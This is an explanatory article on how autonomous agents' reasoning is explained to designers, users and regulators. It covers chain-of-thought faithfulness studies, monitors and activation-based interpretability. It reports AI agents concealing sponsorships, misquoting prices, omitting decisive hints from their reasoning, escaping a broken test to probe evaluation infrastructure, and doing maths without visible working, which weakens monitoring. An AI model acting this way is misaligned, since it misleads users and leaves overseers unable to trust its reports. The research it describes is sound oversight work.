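# Internal and external explanation of autonomous agents: what designers, users and regulators are told, and whether the accounts agree

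## Who an agent's explanation is for

An autonomous agent is a computer system that observes its surroundings and acts on them to reach a goal, without a person directing each step. Examples include a self-driving car and a program built on a language model that finds, compares and buys flights for a user. *What Is an Intelligent System?* (Molina, 2026) defines an agent as autonomous for a given task if, without the user's help, it can turn a request into a sequence of actions that fulfils it. Molina grades systems on five levels, from those that only supply information to those that carry out the whole operation alone. At the third level, the user still confirms every action in advance. Above that level, an action has often already happened by the time anyone asks why, and an explanation may be the user's main way to check it.

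*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) takes one definition of explanation from earlier work by Josephson and Josephson, "an assignment of causal responsibility". By this definition, an explanation names what caused the behaviour. The paper also cites the psychologist Denis Hilton's point that finding causes is not enough, because explaining takes an exchange between two parties. An explanation therefore involves both a claim about causes and a listener who has to be able to use it. The listener may have no use for a complete list of causes, and may find an account helpful even though it gets the causes wrong.

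An *internal explanation* is an account of an agent's reasoning for the people who build and repair it. An *external explanation* is an account of an agent's behaviour for anyone else, including users, people affected by its actions, regulators, investigators and courts. Designers work from the *internal record*, which is everything they can inspect. It includes the execution trace (the time-ordered log of inputs, tool calls, results and outputs), the chain of thought (the text a language model writes while working) and the activations (the numbers computed inside the network). This distinction goes back to the expert systems of the 1970s, which were rule-based programs for tasks such as diagnosis. Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019) observe in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* that the first explanations of this kind were raw reasoning traces that took no account of any reader except the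 system's designer.

Some of the literature uses these two terms differently. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) call an explanation internal if a system develops it to help its own reasoning. For instance, a planning program that reaches a dead end may work out which earlier choice caused the failure, so that it can go straight back to that choice. They call an explanation external if the system offers it to another agent, human or machine, so a fault report for an engineer would count as external. Here, that fault report is internal because the engineer can open the system and change it. Sreedharan and colleagues also recognise this difference between readers, noting that people who are debugging a system will accept material in the machine's own terms that a lay observer could not follow.

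### What each audience needs

In an invented example, a traveller asks a travel agent program for the cheapest refundable flight to a city. The program's execution trace shows one at £240, but the program books another refundable flight at £285 because its operator's instructions favour a partner airline. It then tells the traveller that the flight it booked was "the best match".

The designer has to treat this as a possible fault and locate it. Zhou and Danks (2020), in *Different “Intelligibility” for Different Folks*, group the people around an autonomous system by their goals, and hold that those with an engineer's goals need to understand its internal causal process because they have to intervene in it. The designer already knows from the trace that the search found the £240 fare, but still has to learn which sentence of the operator's instructions led the program to its choice, and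 whether it books the cheaper flight once that sentence is removed. The program may not have malfunctioned, in which case the instruction or the closing message needs repair. The designer also has to think beyond this one traveller. Ward, in *Interpretability requirements*, notes that developers generally need to understand a model's logic as a whole, while end users need the reasons for individual decisions.

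The traveller doesn't need most of this. According to Zhou and Danks, users need to know what a system is for and in which conditions it works, so that they can predict it and decide when to rely on it. Here, that means knowing whether the program looks for the cheapest fare at all. People affected by a decision need to know what would have changed the outcome. In a consumer service, the user is usually also the person affected, so the traveller will also want to know whether the £240 flight would have been chosen without the partner deal. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) calls the benefit of such knowledge "actionability", meaning that people learn what options they have, including whether to contest what the agent did. The £285 ticket is refundable, so the traveller could cancel it and buy the cheaper one, but only if they know it exists.

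A consumer regulator has to decide who is responsible for the extra £45. In *Six kinds of explanation for AI (one is useless)*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that the law can hold only humans accountable, so the useful explanation for liability concerns what people did in building, selling and running the system. She points out that an auditor asks a bank for its accounts and doesn't need a map of its employees' synapses. By that reasoning, the regulator should ask for the partner contract, the operator's instructions and the name of whoever approved them. Similarly, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent as they are for an employee, even if another firm supplied it.

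Records of human decisions do not show how an agent acted on them, though. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models on a task close to the invented booking. Each model played a flight-booking assistant whose instructions suggested, but did not require, that it prioritise sponsoring airlines. It then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a non-sponsored one at little more than half the price. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, but rates varied widely, with Grok 4.1 Fast at 83% and Claude 4.5 Opus at 28%. A regulator who had read only the instructions could not have told those two models apart. Bryson's answer would be to log inputs and outputs as well, as she recommends for probably all AI that affects decisions about outsiders.

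Companies can know just as little about their own agents. Liu (2026), in *TourMart*, imagines a compliance officer at an online travel firm who can report that bookings are up 3.1% but cannot tell the board whether the assistant steers customers towards higher commissions. Liu proposes showing the same traveller the same offer twice, once with a message from a model given information about the commission and once with a bare factual description, and counting how often the decision changes. In tests that used language models in place of travellers, the first message raised acceptances by 7.7 percentage points in one configuration and 3.5 in another. Liu acknowledges that it is unknown whether real customers would respond to the same degree.

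### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is *faithful* to the degree that it describes what actually produced the behaviour, and *plausible* to the degree that it convinces its audience. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticised researchers for repeatedly conflating the two, and argued that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes to be the program's real reasoning.

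An explanation can be useful to users even if it is wholly unfaithful to how the system works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words on which its answer supposedly depended, but in fact highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People using this system would do better at their task, because highlighted punctuation would warn them off the wrong answers, yet every highlight would misdescribe how the system reached its answer. Better decisions by users are therefore not evidence that an explanation is faithful. Favourable ratings are not evidence either, because people cannot judge whether an account matches a process they do not understand, so their ratings measure plausibility. According to Molina, users can show whether an explanation is understandable, but only the developer, who knows the internal processes,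 can assess whether it is faithful.

"The best match" is a plausible explanation because it is short, sounds like an answer to the request, and gives users no reason to question it. Rosenfeld and Richardson would call it a justification, a reason to accept a decision that need not reflect how the system made it. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) defines a plausible explanation as one that is coherent with human reasoning and understanding. Language models produce such explanations easily because they learned from human writing. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats plausibility as an incentive of the explainer, which makes pursuing it an ethical matter. Sreedharan and colleagues worry similarly about systems that learn from feedback which explanations make users happy, because users may be satisfied with a misleading account that tells them what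 they want to hear.

No explanation can be perfectly faithful, because any explanation simplifies the process it describes and so loses information. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore asked for faithfulness to be treated as a matter of degree, so that an explanation could be faithful enough to be useful for a particular model and kind of input. This degree has proved difficult to measure because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly. They use indirect tests instead, each with its own assumptions, and the results vary across tasks and models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

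### Three tests of consistency

A more modest check is to compare the accounts with the record and with each other. Explanations are *consistent* if the external one passes three tests:

1. **Truth.** It is true of the internal record.
2. **No misleading omission.** It leaves out nothing that would reverse the conclusion its audience draws.
3. **No contradiction between audiences.** It does not conflict with what the agent or its operator tells anyone else.

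Two of these tests go back to the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers follow certain maxims, such as saying nothing they believe false and giving as much information as the listener needs. Wu and colleagues based their experiments on those maxims and classed a missing price or an undisclosed sponsorship as a breach of the second maxim. Grice's maxims apply to one conversation at a time, so none of them corresponds to the third test.

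On the ordinary reading, "the best match" fails the test of truth, because the traveller asked for the cheapest refundable flight and the trace shows that the £240 flight matched that request better. A defender of the program could reply that "best" is vague, and that the £285 flight did come first in a ranking that counted the partnership. The explanation would still fail the second test. It leads the traveller to conclude that no cheaper refundable flight was on offer, and it omits the £240 fare and the partner preference, either of which would overturn that conclusion.

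Omission is also the more common failure in the experiments. The models that Wu and colleagues tested rarely misrepresented the features of a flight. But when the user had asked for a particular airline and the model brought up a sponsored rival, GPT-5.1 failed to disclose the sponsorship 89% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 98%. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the work on ten open-weight models, some of them newer, and two from OpenAI. The open-weight models left the sponsorship unclear in 72% of such cases. An early mistake in that replication shows how much the measured rate of concealment depends on which text is graded. Maier and colleagues used another language model to grade the replies, and at first it also received the chains of thought, which contained the words "Sponsoring Partners". It counted the sponsorship as disclosed when it appeared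 only in the chain of thought, which the user never saw, and the measured rate of concealment was 3%, against about 96% in the original study.

Agents can also tell users things that are false. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes a benchmark run in which an airline agent built on Mistral-Large-3 told a customer that an upgrade would cost $69 more. The customer agreed, and the system charged $209. The agent had also said the original fare was $131, although its own trace showed $161. The run received full marks because the benchmark's score ignored what the agent had told the customer.

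The third test compares the accounts given to two audiences. Suppose the travel company tells the regulator that its program ranks partner airlines first. That statement and "the best match" give different causes for the same booking, so the test fails. If the company tells the regulator "the best match" as well, the test passes, even though both audiences are now misled. The test is therefore worth little without the other two, and only someone who has both accounts can run it. It still allows explanations to vary by audience, and a working group of the engineering body IEEE distinguishes five kinds of stakeholder. In an example from Sreedharan and colleagues, a doctor explains a diagnosis one way to the patient and another way to medical colleagues, and both explanations can be true. Dazeley, Vamplew and colleagues (2021), in *Levels of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human-Aligned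 Conversational Explanations*, likewise expect a self-driving car to explain an accident differently to its user and to the authorities, provided that someone can verify that the explanation is not hiding the true reasons.

Zhou and Danks would object that the test of truth is too strict, because a false statement can sometimes improve a person's practical understanding, typically by leaving out details that do not matter to that person's goals. If the program claimed to have checked every airline when it had skipped a few that do not fly the route, the traveller would lose nothing. But this defence holds for only one listener at a time, and explanations get passed on. In its guidance, the CMA gives the example of an agent that finds customers the cheapest deals, and says the business should disclose how much of the market the search covered, how the service ranks results, and any links with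 suppliers. For a regulator working from that list, the claim to have checked every airline would be a wrong answer to the first item. Saying less is a safer way to simplify than saying something untrue, and the second test allows it as long as the listener would still reach the same conclusion.

An explanation can pass all three tests and still be unfaithful, because the record may be incomplete. *State over Tokens* (2025) collects evidence that a model's written reasoning can omit factors that were critical to its answer. Suppose the travel program had written in its chain of thought that the £285 flight left at a convenient time, and had never mentioned the partner airline. A message telling the traveller the same thing would agree with the written reasoning, and a designer who read only that reasoning would find nothing wrong. To find out how the partnership affected the choice, the designer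 would have to remove the instruction and run the booking again.

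## What designers can see: logs, written reasoning and internal activity

The travel program's designer can examine its execution trace, chain of thought and activations to find out why it booked the £285 flight. Any company can log what its agent does, but a company that rents its language model from another firm may receive only a summary of the chain of thought and normally has no access to the activations.

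### The execution trace

For the invented booking, the trace would contain the traveller's request, the operator's instructions, the search and the fares it returned, the purchase and the closing message. Designers can use the trace to find out what the agent did and what information it had at the time.

Designers usually look for the earliest step that went wrong, because later steps may only have carried the mistake forward. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, warn that an early error in a multi-step system can spread through every task that depends on it. For example, a travel program that misreads the dates will search, compare and book correctly for the wrong week. Zhu and colleagues also point out that most current methods of explanation, developed for static models, suit agents poorly. Some agents keep a memory between sessions or hand work to other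 agents, so the step that went wrong may be in the log of an earlier session or another agent.

People cannot read long traces in bulk, so evaluators use automated monitors. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built one to search its test logs for cheating and checked it against examples people had found by hand. Because the monitor may still miss cases, AISI treats its counts as lower bounds. In one case, a configuration error had made a cybersecurity test impossible to solve. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert.

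A trace of that episode shows what the model ran and where, but not what led it to do so. The order of events in the booking does not identify the cause either, because every sentence in the instructions comes before the choice of a partner airline, not just the one favouring partner airlines. The designer can test whether that sentence mattered by rerunning the booking without it. One rerun is not enough, because language models usually pick their words partly at random and may book different flights for identical requests. The designer needs to compare how often the model books a partner airline across many runs with the sentence and many without it.

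### The chain of thought

The chain of thought shows which considerations the model put into words before it acted, which can help the designer choose a sentence to delete. If the program wrote "partner airlines take priority" just before it bought the ticket, the designer knows to look for a sentence about partner airlines.

The text can also affect the outcome, because a language model generates each word from all the words before it, including its own. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) accept that writing out steps helps models split a problem into manageable parts. But a model also computes a great deal between words, and none of that has to appear in the text. The paper describes a model working out a triangle's perimeter. It calculates the longest side as 16, when the correct length is 13, then adds 13 to the other two sides without mentioning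 the change, so anyone who followed the written steps would get a different answer from the model's.

Such gaps can lead a designer to look for a fault in the wrong part of a system. In a hypothetical case from the same paper, a self-driving car's vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a fixed sign, while the chain of thought reports no obstacles ahead. Engineers who trusted the chain of thought would check why the system failed to detect the cyclist, when the fault was in classification.

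### The hint experiment

To measure how often a chain of thought leaves out something that changed the answer, researchers need to know what changed it. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic solved this problem in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by planting the cause themselves. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment on a wider set of models, using these steps:

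1. Put a multiple-choice question to the model, and record its answer and chain of thought.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor favours option C.
3. Keep the case only if the model changed its answer to the one in the hint.
4. Check whether the chain of thought from the second run acknowledges the hint.

The result is a ratio:

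*faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced answers*

Suppose researchers add a hint to 500 questions. The model switches to the hinted option on 100 of them, and its chain of thought mentions the hint in 25 of those 100 cases, a rate of 25%. The other 400 questions are excluded because the hint had no visible effect on the answers.

In the Anthropic experiment, the rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, two reasoning models from early 2025. In a similar test a few months earlier, Chua and Evans (2025, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*) found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training.

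Young's 2026 study tested 12 open-weight models and collected 10,276 answers that hints had influenced. The share of these answers in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. This share had little to do with model size and depended more on the kind of hint. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the influential hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation.

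These figures do not show that reasoning became more faithful between 2025 and 2026, because Young also measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the Anthropic figure for the same model. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. The grading method also affects the results. Grading the same answers with one automated judge gave an overall rate of 69.7%, while a procedure that began with a keyword search gave 82.6%. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. Comparisons between models in the same study are therefore more reliable than comparisons between studies.

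Young also compared the models' reasoning with their final answers. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as suppression, but the models were asked to select an option, not to explain it, so some of the gap may reflect short answers. A user who saw only the answer would often have missed an influence that a designer could see in the log.

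### What an unmentioned hint proves

Barez and colleagues see such results as evidence that a chain of thought is not, by itself, an explanation of the model. They hold that a faithful explanation must be soundly reasoned, causally affect the answer and disclose all the relevant causes. Reasoning that omits a decisive hint fails the last requirement. They also cite an experiment by Turpin and colleagues in which the correct option was always in the same position in the prompt's examples. The models often chose that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their written reasoning supported the wrong answers without mentioning position. Barez and colleagues are concerned because many researchers rely on chains of thought to interpret models. They estimated that 244 papers did so in a sample of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought, including 17 of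 the 27 on autonomous systems.

Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that reasoning can leave out a hint and still carry its influence. The professor's opinion may lead the model to write steps that favour option C, and those steps may then lead it to answer C. In that case, the written reasoning helped to produce the answer without ever naming the professor. They tested this idea with causal mediation analysis, which separates two routes by mixing parts of the two runs:

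- **Direct effect.** Add the hint to the question, but keep the reasoning from the run without it. Measure how much the probability of the hinted answer rises.
- **Indirect effect.** Leave the hint out of the question, but insert the reasoning from the hinted run. Measure the rise again.

In Zaman and Srivastava's main experiment, the professor hint had an indirect effect above zero for all three small models on every task. The written steps could therefore influence the answer even though they did not mention the hint. They may still not have been needed in the original run, because the model could have settled on C before writing a persuasive argument for it, and that argument could then sway a model that had not seen the hint. When the hint was an answer key in the question's metadata, the direct effect was generally larger. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that this kind of hint encourages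 the model to take the answer and justify it afterwards.

They also generated 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of several would mention the hint. For one model given the professor hint, that chance was close to 90% with 16 responses. They conclude that many of the supposedly unfaithful texts were merely incomplete, since any short text must compress what happened in the network. A designer could likewise rerun a puzzling case and read every chain of thought. This would not always work, because extra responses made little difference for the metadata hint in the small models.

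They acknowledge a weakness in their evidence. The automated judge that decided whether a text mentioned the hint was often wrong, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. They repeated two of their other tests using only texts that contained none of the hint's words, and the findings held. They do not claim that all chains of thought are faithful.

Much of this dispute is about what "faithful" requires. Barez and colleagues include completeness in the definition, while Zaman and Srivastava treat it as a separate property. The distinction is useful for researchers but is little help to a designer with a fault to repair. A page of chemistry supporting option C may have led the model to choose C, but a designer who read it would not learn that the professor's opinion had shaped the chemistry.

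Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested models' reasoning without using hints. They deleted one sentence of the reasoning at a time and checked whether the answer changed. When the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, a deletion changed GPT-5.4's answer 0.1% of the time and the answer of o4-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model, 88.3% of the time. They call reasoning like GPT-5.4's "decorative", but their test cannot distinguish unused steps from redundant ones. If four sentences each describe a film as slow, the other three still support the same verdict after one is deleted. Their follow-up experiment is consistent with redundancy. In invented tasks, deletions changed Claude Opus's answer 3% of the time when there was a single cue and 35% of the time when cues conflicted.

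Both this study and Young's tested GPT-OSS-120B. It acknowledged hints 84.9% of the time, the second-highest rate, but deleting a step from its reasoning changed its verdict on a film review only 0.3% of the time. A designer therefore cannot judge from a single score how far to trust a model's written reasoning.

Reading an agent's reasoning can make a monitor worse at detecting violations. Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, reported on an AISI security simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of GPT-6 Astra. The reviewer missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI's published account doesn't give the number of records or explain why the reviewer missed more violations with the reasoning. The reasoning may have supplied plausible justifications for actions that would otherwise have looked suspicious.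 In other experiments, however, monitors that read the reasoning caught problems that the actions alone had not revealed.

Visible reasoning is also becoming a less complete record. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes tests for AISI's December 2026 report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026). According to the article, GPT-6 Astra wrote no working when it solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Without written working, earlier models could solve only problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes.

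### Activations

When a model doesn't write out its reasoning, its activations are the only direct evidence of how it reached its answer. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer of the network produces for every word or part of a word it processes. People can't interpret these numbers just by reading them, so researchers have developed several ways to examine them.

*Probing* tests whether the activations contain a particular piece of information. The designer might record activations from several hundred bookings, half with the partner instruction and half without, and train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier succeeds on new bookings, the activations contain information about the partnership, but the program may not have used it when it chose a flight.

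A related method, the logit lens, converts a network's internal activations into the words they make most likely. Zaman and Srivastava applied it to chains of thought that never mentioned the Stanford professor. Words related to the hint still appeared among the top five at some points inside the network, often where the model was starting a new numbered step.

*Identifying features* breaks the activations into recurring patterns called features. A common tool, the sparse autoencoder, learns a large dictionary of features and describes each activation as a combination of a few of them. Researchers must then work out what each feature represents, usually by inspecting the inputs that activate it most strongly. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that methods which describe activations in ordinary language avoid this step. A feature that becomes active whenever a text mentions commercial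 partners may have caused the £285 booking, but so far the evidence is only a correlation.

*Switching components off* can provide causal evidence. The designer runs the booking again, sets the partner feature to zero partway through the network and lets the rest of the computation continue. If the program now chooses the £240 flight, the feature contributed to the original choice. Researchers can also strengthen a feature or copy in activations from another run. All these interventions need controls, such as a random change of the same size, because a large change may disrupt the network in ways unrelated to the feature. A negative result is harder to interpret, since another part of the network may carry the same information.

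### Turning activations into text

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic published a method for describing activations in plain English, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained two copies of a language model. One receives an activation and writes a description of it, and the other tries to recreate the activation's numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for close matches, on the theory that a description that allows one must contain much of the same information as the activation. Their systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average activation and 1 is a perfect match.

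One case involved evidence from all three layers. In a test before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The trace showed that the tool returned 492 and the model reported 491 to the user, and the model's text did not mention the difference. A designer with only this evidence might have suspected the model of deliberately misreporting the result.

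The descriptions of the activations suggested that the model had calculated 491 before it called the tool, and had then reported its own result. The descriptions referred to deception only at the point where the model gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. They checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributed to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 had contributed more to the answer than one for numbers ending in 92.

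In another test, the researchers asked Claude for a random odd number but included a line of code indicating that even numbers would earn a reward. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although it appeared in the descriptions. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted the original and edited versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations at one point in the prompt. This increased the share of odd answers more than a random change did, which is good evidence that the descriptions had captured a real influence on the answer that the model had not stated.

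The descriptions can also be wrong. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, cites one that attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a prompt that did not contain it. Researchers can catch such errors by rereading the prompt, but they have no similar check for claims about the model's reasoning. They therefore look for themes that recur across several descriptions and try to confirm them by other methods. The system also writes hundreds of words or word fragments for every activation, so designers cannot realistically apply it to every word of a long trace.

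*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that an accurate reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough to regenerate the activation, so the description may still be false. In experiments reported in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a scoring model ranked the true description of an activation above descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was a fluent description of the same activation with one, two or four false claims, the model ranked the true one higher only 56% to 64% of the time (guessing would give 50%).

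More training does not solve the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as training continued. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour but also gained unsupported details.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the false claims by adding a short final stage of training that rewarded accurate statements about the text. They also tested the method on problems closer to a designer's work. In one test, a broken tool made a clerical task impossible, and the small model Qwen3-8B sometimes invented a result without disclosing it. Some descriptions of its activations contained phrases such as "mock license records", suggesting that the result was invented.

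The method did less well at revealing when a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, and none of Bazzani and Mossing's improvements helped. They cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues that tried to predict whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Several methods based on activations, including this one, did no better than reading the transcript. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may hold little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. If so, activations are a poor guide to whether the travel program would have booked the £240 flight without the partner instruction, and the designer still has to rerun the booking to find out.

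### Accurate accounts of an incomplete record

Suppose an employer's hiring agent rejects a woman's application and cites her lack of management experience in its chain of thought. The trace shows that her application lists none. The employer gives her the same reason, so the external explanation matches the record. But if the agent accepts otherwise identical applications with a man's name on them, that explanation is wrong about the cause.

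The designer can discover this by changing the name and running the application again, but only if they think to do so. Discrimination law gives designers a reason to check for sex and race. Karvonen and Marks, cited by Zaman and Srivastava, also knew which attributes to look for when they reduced racial and gender bias in language models by intervening on their activations. In the hint experiment, the researchers know which line to remove because they added it. If nobody suspects an influence and the model does not mention it, no one knows what to test for. The designer's own explanation may then be wrong, and an external explanation that agrees with it will repeat the error.

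## Turning a record of reasoning into an explanation

The traveller who paid £285 can't do much with the travel program's execution trace. To turn it into an explanation, a person or another program has to choose what to include, put it into ordinary language and perhaps add background that the traveller lacks. Each change can introduce an error. Developers have done this in three main ways: replaying the recorded steps in words, working out a new argument for the result, and assembling statements that each cite an entry in the record.

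### Replaying the steps

MYCIN, an expert system from Stanford University in the 1970s, advised doctors on which organism was causing an infection and which drugs to prescribe. Experts supplied its medical knowledge as if-then rules. Under one rule, if an organism was gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and round, there was "strongly suggestive evidence" that it was *Neisseria*. The rule had a certainty factor of 0.8, where 1 means certain.

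MYCIN reasoned backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules for inferring the organism's identity and checked their conditions. If its data did not show whether a condition held, establishing that became a new goal, and it either tried further rules or prompted the doctor for the answer.

MYCIN's explanations began with a debugging command. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by members of the project, Edward Shortliffe added the command to display the current rule in the programming language LISP. The team then realised that showing the rule in English would partly explain to a doctor why the program had asked its question. Randall Davis later turned the command into WHY and added another, HOW.

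Both commands relied on a record called the history tree, which Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. Each point in the tree was a goal, for which the program stored the question or rules it had used, whether each rule had succeeded and, if not, why it had failed. The program answered WHY by moving up the tree to the purpose of a question, and HOW by moving down to the grounds for a conclusion. The rules drew on only 60 building blocks, each with an English template, so the program could translate a new rule into English without anyone writing an explanation for it.

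In a sample consultation, MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, and the user typed WHY. MYCIN replied that the answer would help determine the organism's category. It listed what it had already established, including that the organism was gram-negative and rod-shaped, and then printed the rule it was trying to apply: if the patient had not caught the infection in hospital, the organism probably belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*. When the user typed WHY again, MYCIN replied that the category would help identify the organism. The user then asked HOW it had determined that the organism could live with or without oxygen, and it named Rule 27. When asked HOW it had obtained the staining result, it answered "You said so" and gave the number of the question.

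These answers were faithful in a way that a chain of thought may not be, because the rule on the screen was a translation of the rule the program was running. They also helped engineers find faults. If the conclusion about oxygen was wrong, the answer to HOW identified the rule to check. The history tree could also help explain why the program had *not* reached a conclusion. For example, to explain why it had ruled out *Neisseria*, the program could find the rules that conclude *Neisseria* and report what had blocked them.

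### What the rules left out

The project's history cites a survey of 200 physicians in which good explanations were the most important requirement for a computer consultant. But a replay of the reasoning could only repeat what was in the rules, and the rules often lacked the reasons a doctor would look for.

William Clancey discovered how much MYCIN's rules left out when he built GUIDON, a program that used them to teach medical students. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* gives the example of a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The reason is that the drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but the rule doesn't mention bones or teeth. MYCIN's developers left this out because the program could reach the right decision without it. Wallis and Shortliffe's *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*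 describes a similar gap. MYCIN recommended certain drugs in pairs for one serious infection, but its explanation did not mention that the two drugs work better together.

The order of the questions could be just as puzzling. In one of Clancey's examples, MYCIN asked whether a patient with meningitis was a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences against infection. The user had to type WHY three times to find out how this related to the cause of the meningitis. If the patient was not a compromised host, the rules implied that the patient was not immunosuppressed and so had not received steroids. A doctor could have asked directly about steroid treatment, which would have pointed to *E. coli* or two other bacteria.

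MYCIN could not explain the order of its questions because its rules did not contain the reasons for it. Parts of the order reflected a doctor's strategy, which rule writers had built into the sequence of a rule's conditions. Other parts had no medical meaning, because the program tried competing rules in the order in which people had entered them. Clancey points out that one question often came before another only because of how the rules were numbered.

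A replay also gives every reader the same explanation. In *Explaining reasoning*, a review of the field, Southwick (1991) complains that traces expose variable names and include rules that exist only for efficiency or housekeeping. An engineer may need to see those rules, but a doctor reading the same trace has to work out which parts are about the patient.

Wallis and Shortliffe tried to solve this by shortening the chain. In their prototype, each concept had scores for complexity and importance, and users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10. The program left out concepts that were too simple or too difficult for the user, unless they were important, and linked the steps on either side. In one example, seven steps lead from overactive parathyroid glands to kidney stones. A user at level 3 was told only that the glands raise calcium in the blood and that the calcium causes the stones.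 This shorter account is still true, but it cannot include reasons that were missing from the original chain, so Wallis and Shortliffe also let the system's builders attach a written justification to a rule.

*XPLAIN* describes William Swartout's system of the same name, which recorded the reasons behind an expert system's steps by writing the expert system itself. Developers gave XPLAIN facts about a subject and principles for acting on them. Each principle included its goal and the facts that justified it. XPLAIN then broke the main goal into smaller ones until it reached steps that a computer could carry out, and it recorded each decision. When the finished program ran, XPLAIN could combine this record with the execution trace to explain which steps had run and why they were in the program.

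Southwick illustrates the difference with a program that attributes a car's failure to a clogged fuel filter. A replay of the program's reasoning would include the spluttering engine and a rule connecting spluttering with the filter. An explanation that drew on the underlying facts could add that a clogged filter stops petrol from reaching the carburettor.

XPLAIN produced good explanations, but Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, judged them best suited to engineers. Its successor, the Explainable Expert System, required developers to supply extra knowledge that was not needed to get the right answers, and Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues (1998) observed in *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations* that developers were slow to adopt such a framework. A travel company could likewise record who added the partner instruction and why. The program would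 book flights just as well without that information, but if the company didn't record it, nobody could recover it later from the trace.

### Reconstructing an argument

Wick and Thompson (1989) separated explaining from reasoning altogether in *Reconstructive Explanation*. They developed the idea further in *Reconstructive expert system explanation* (1992) and argued that existing explanations suited engineers far better than users because they were little more than detailed traces. They thought an effective explanation often has to reorganise the reasoning substantially and add information.

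After the expert system had finished, their system, REX, took the original data and the expert system's conclusion and searched its own knowledge of the subject for a causal chain connecting them. The expert system's steps were the *line of reasoning*, and REX's chain was the *line of explanation*. The two could differ because REX used its own knowledge and did not have to follow the expert system's steps.

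According to Wick, engineers could choose whatever method solved the problem best without worrying whether users would understand it. If the method was too complicated for a particular user, the explainer could substitute a simpler one that led to the same answer.

Wick also argued that human experts explain things in much the same way. They do not remember every detail of how they solved a problem, so they combine what they remember with other knowledge, such as material from textbooks. He suggested that this freedom may partly account for the quality of human explanations. Clancey's experience supports this description of experts. When his team asked physicians to justify rules they followed, the physicians very often could not. Some answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had consciously taken.

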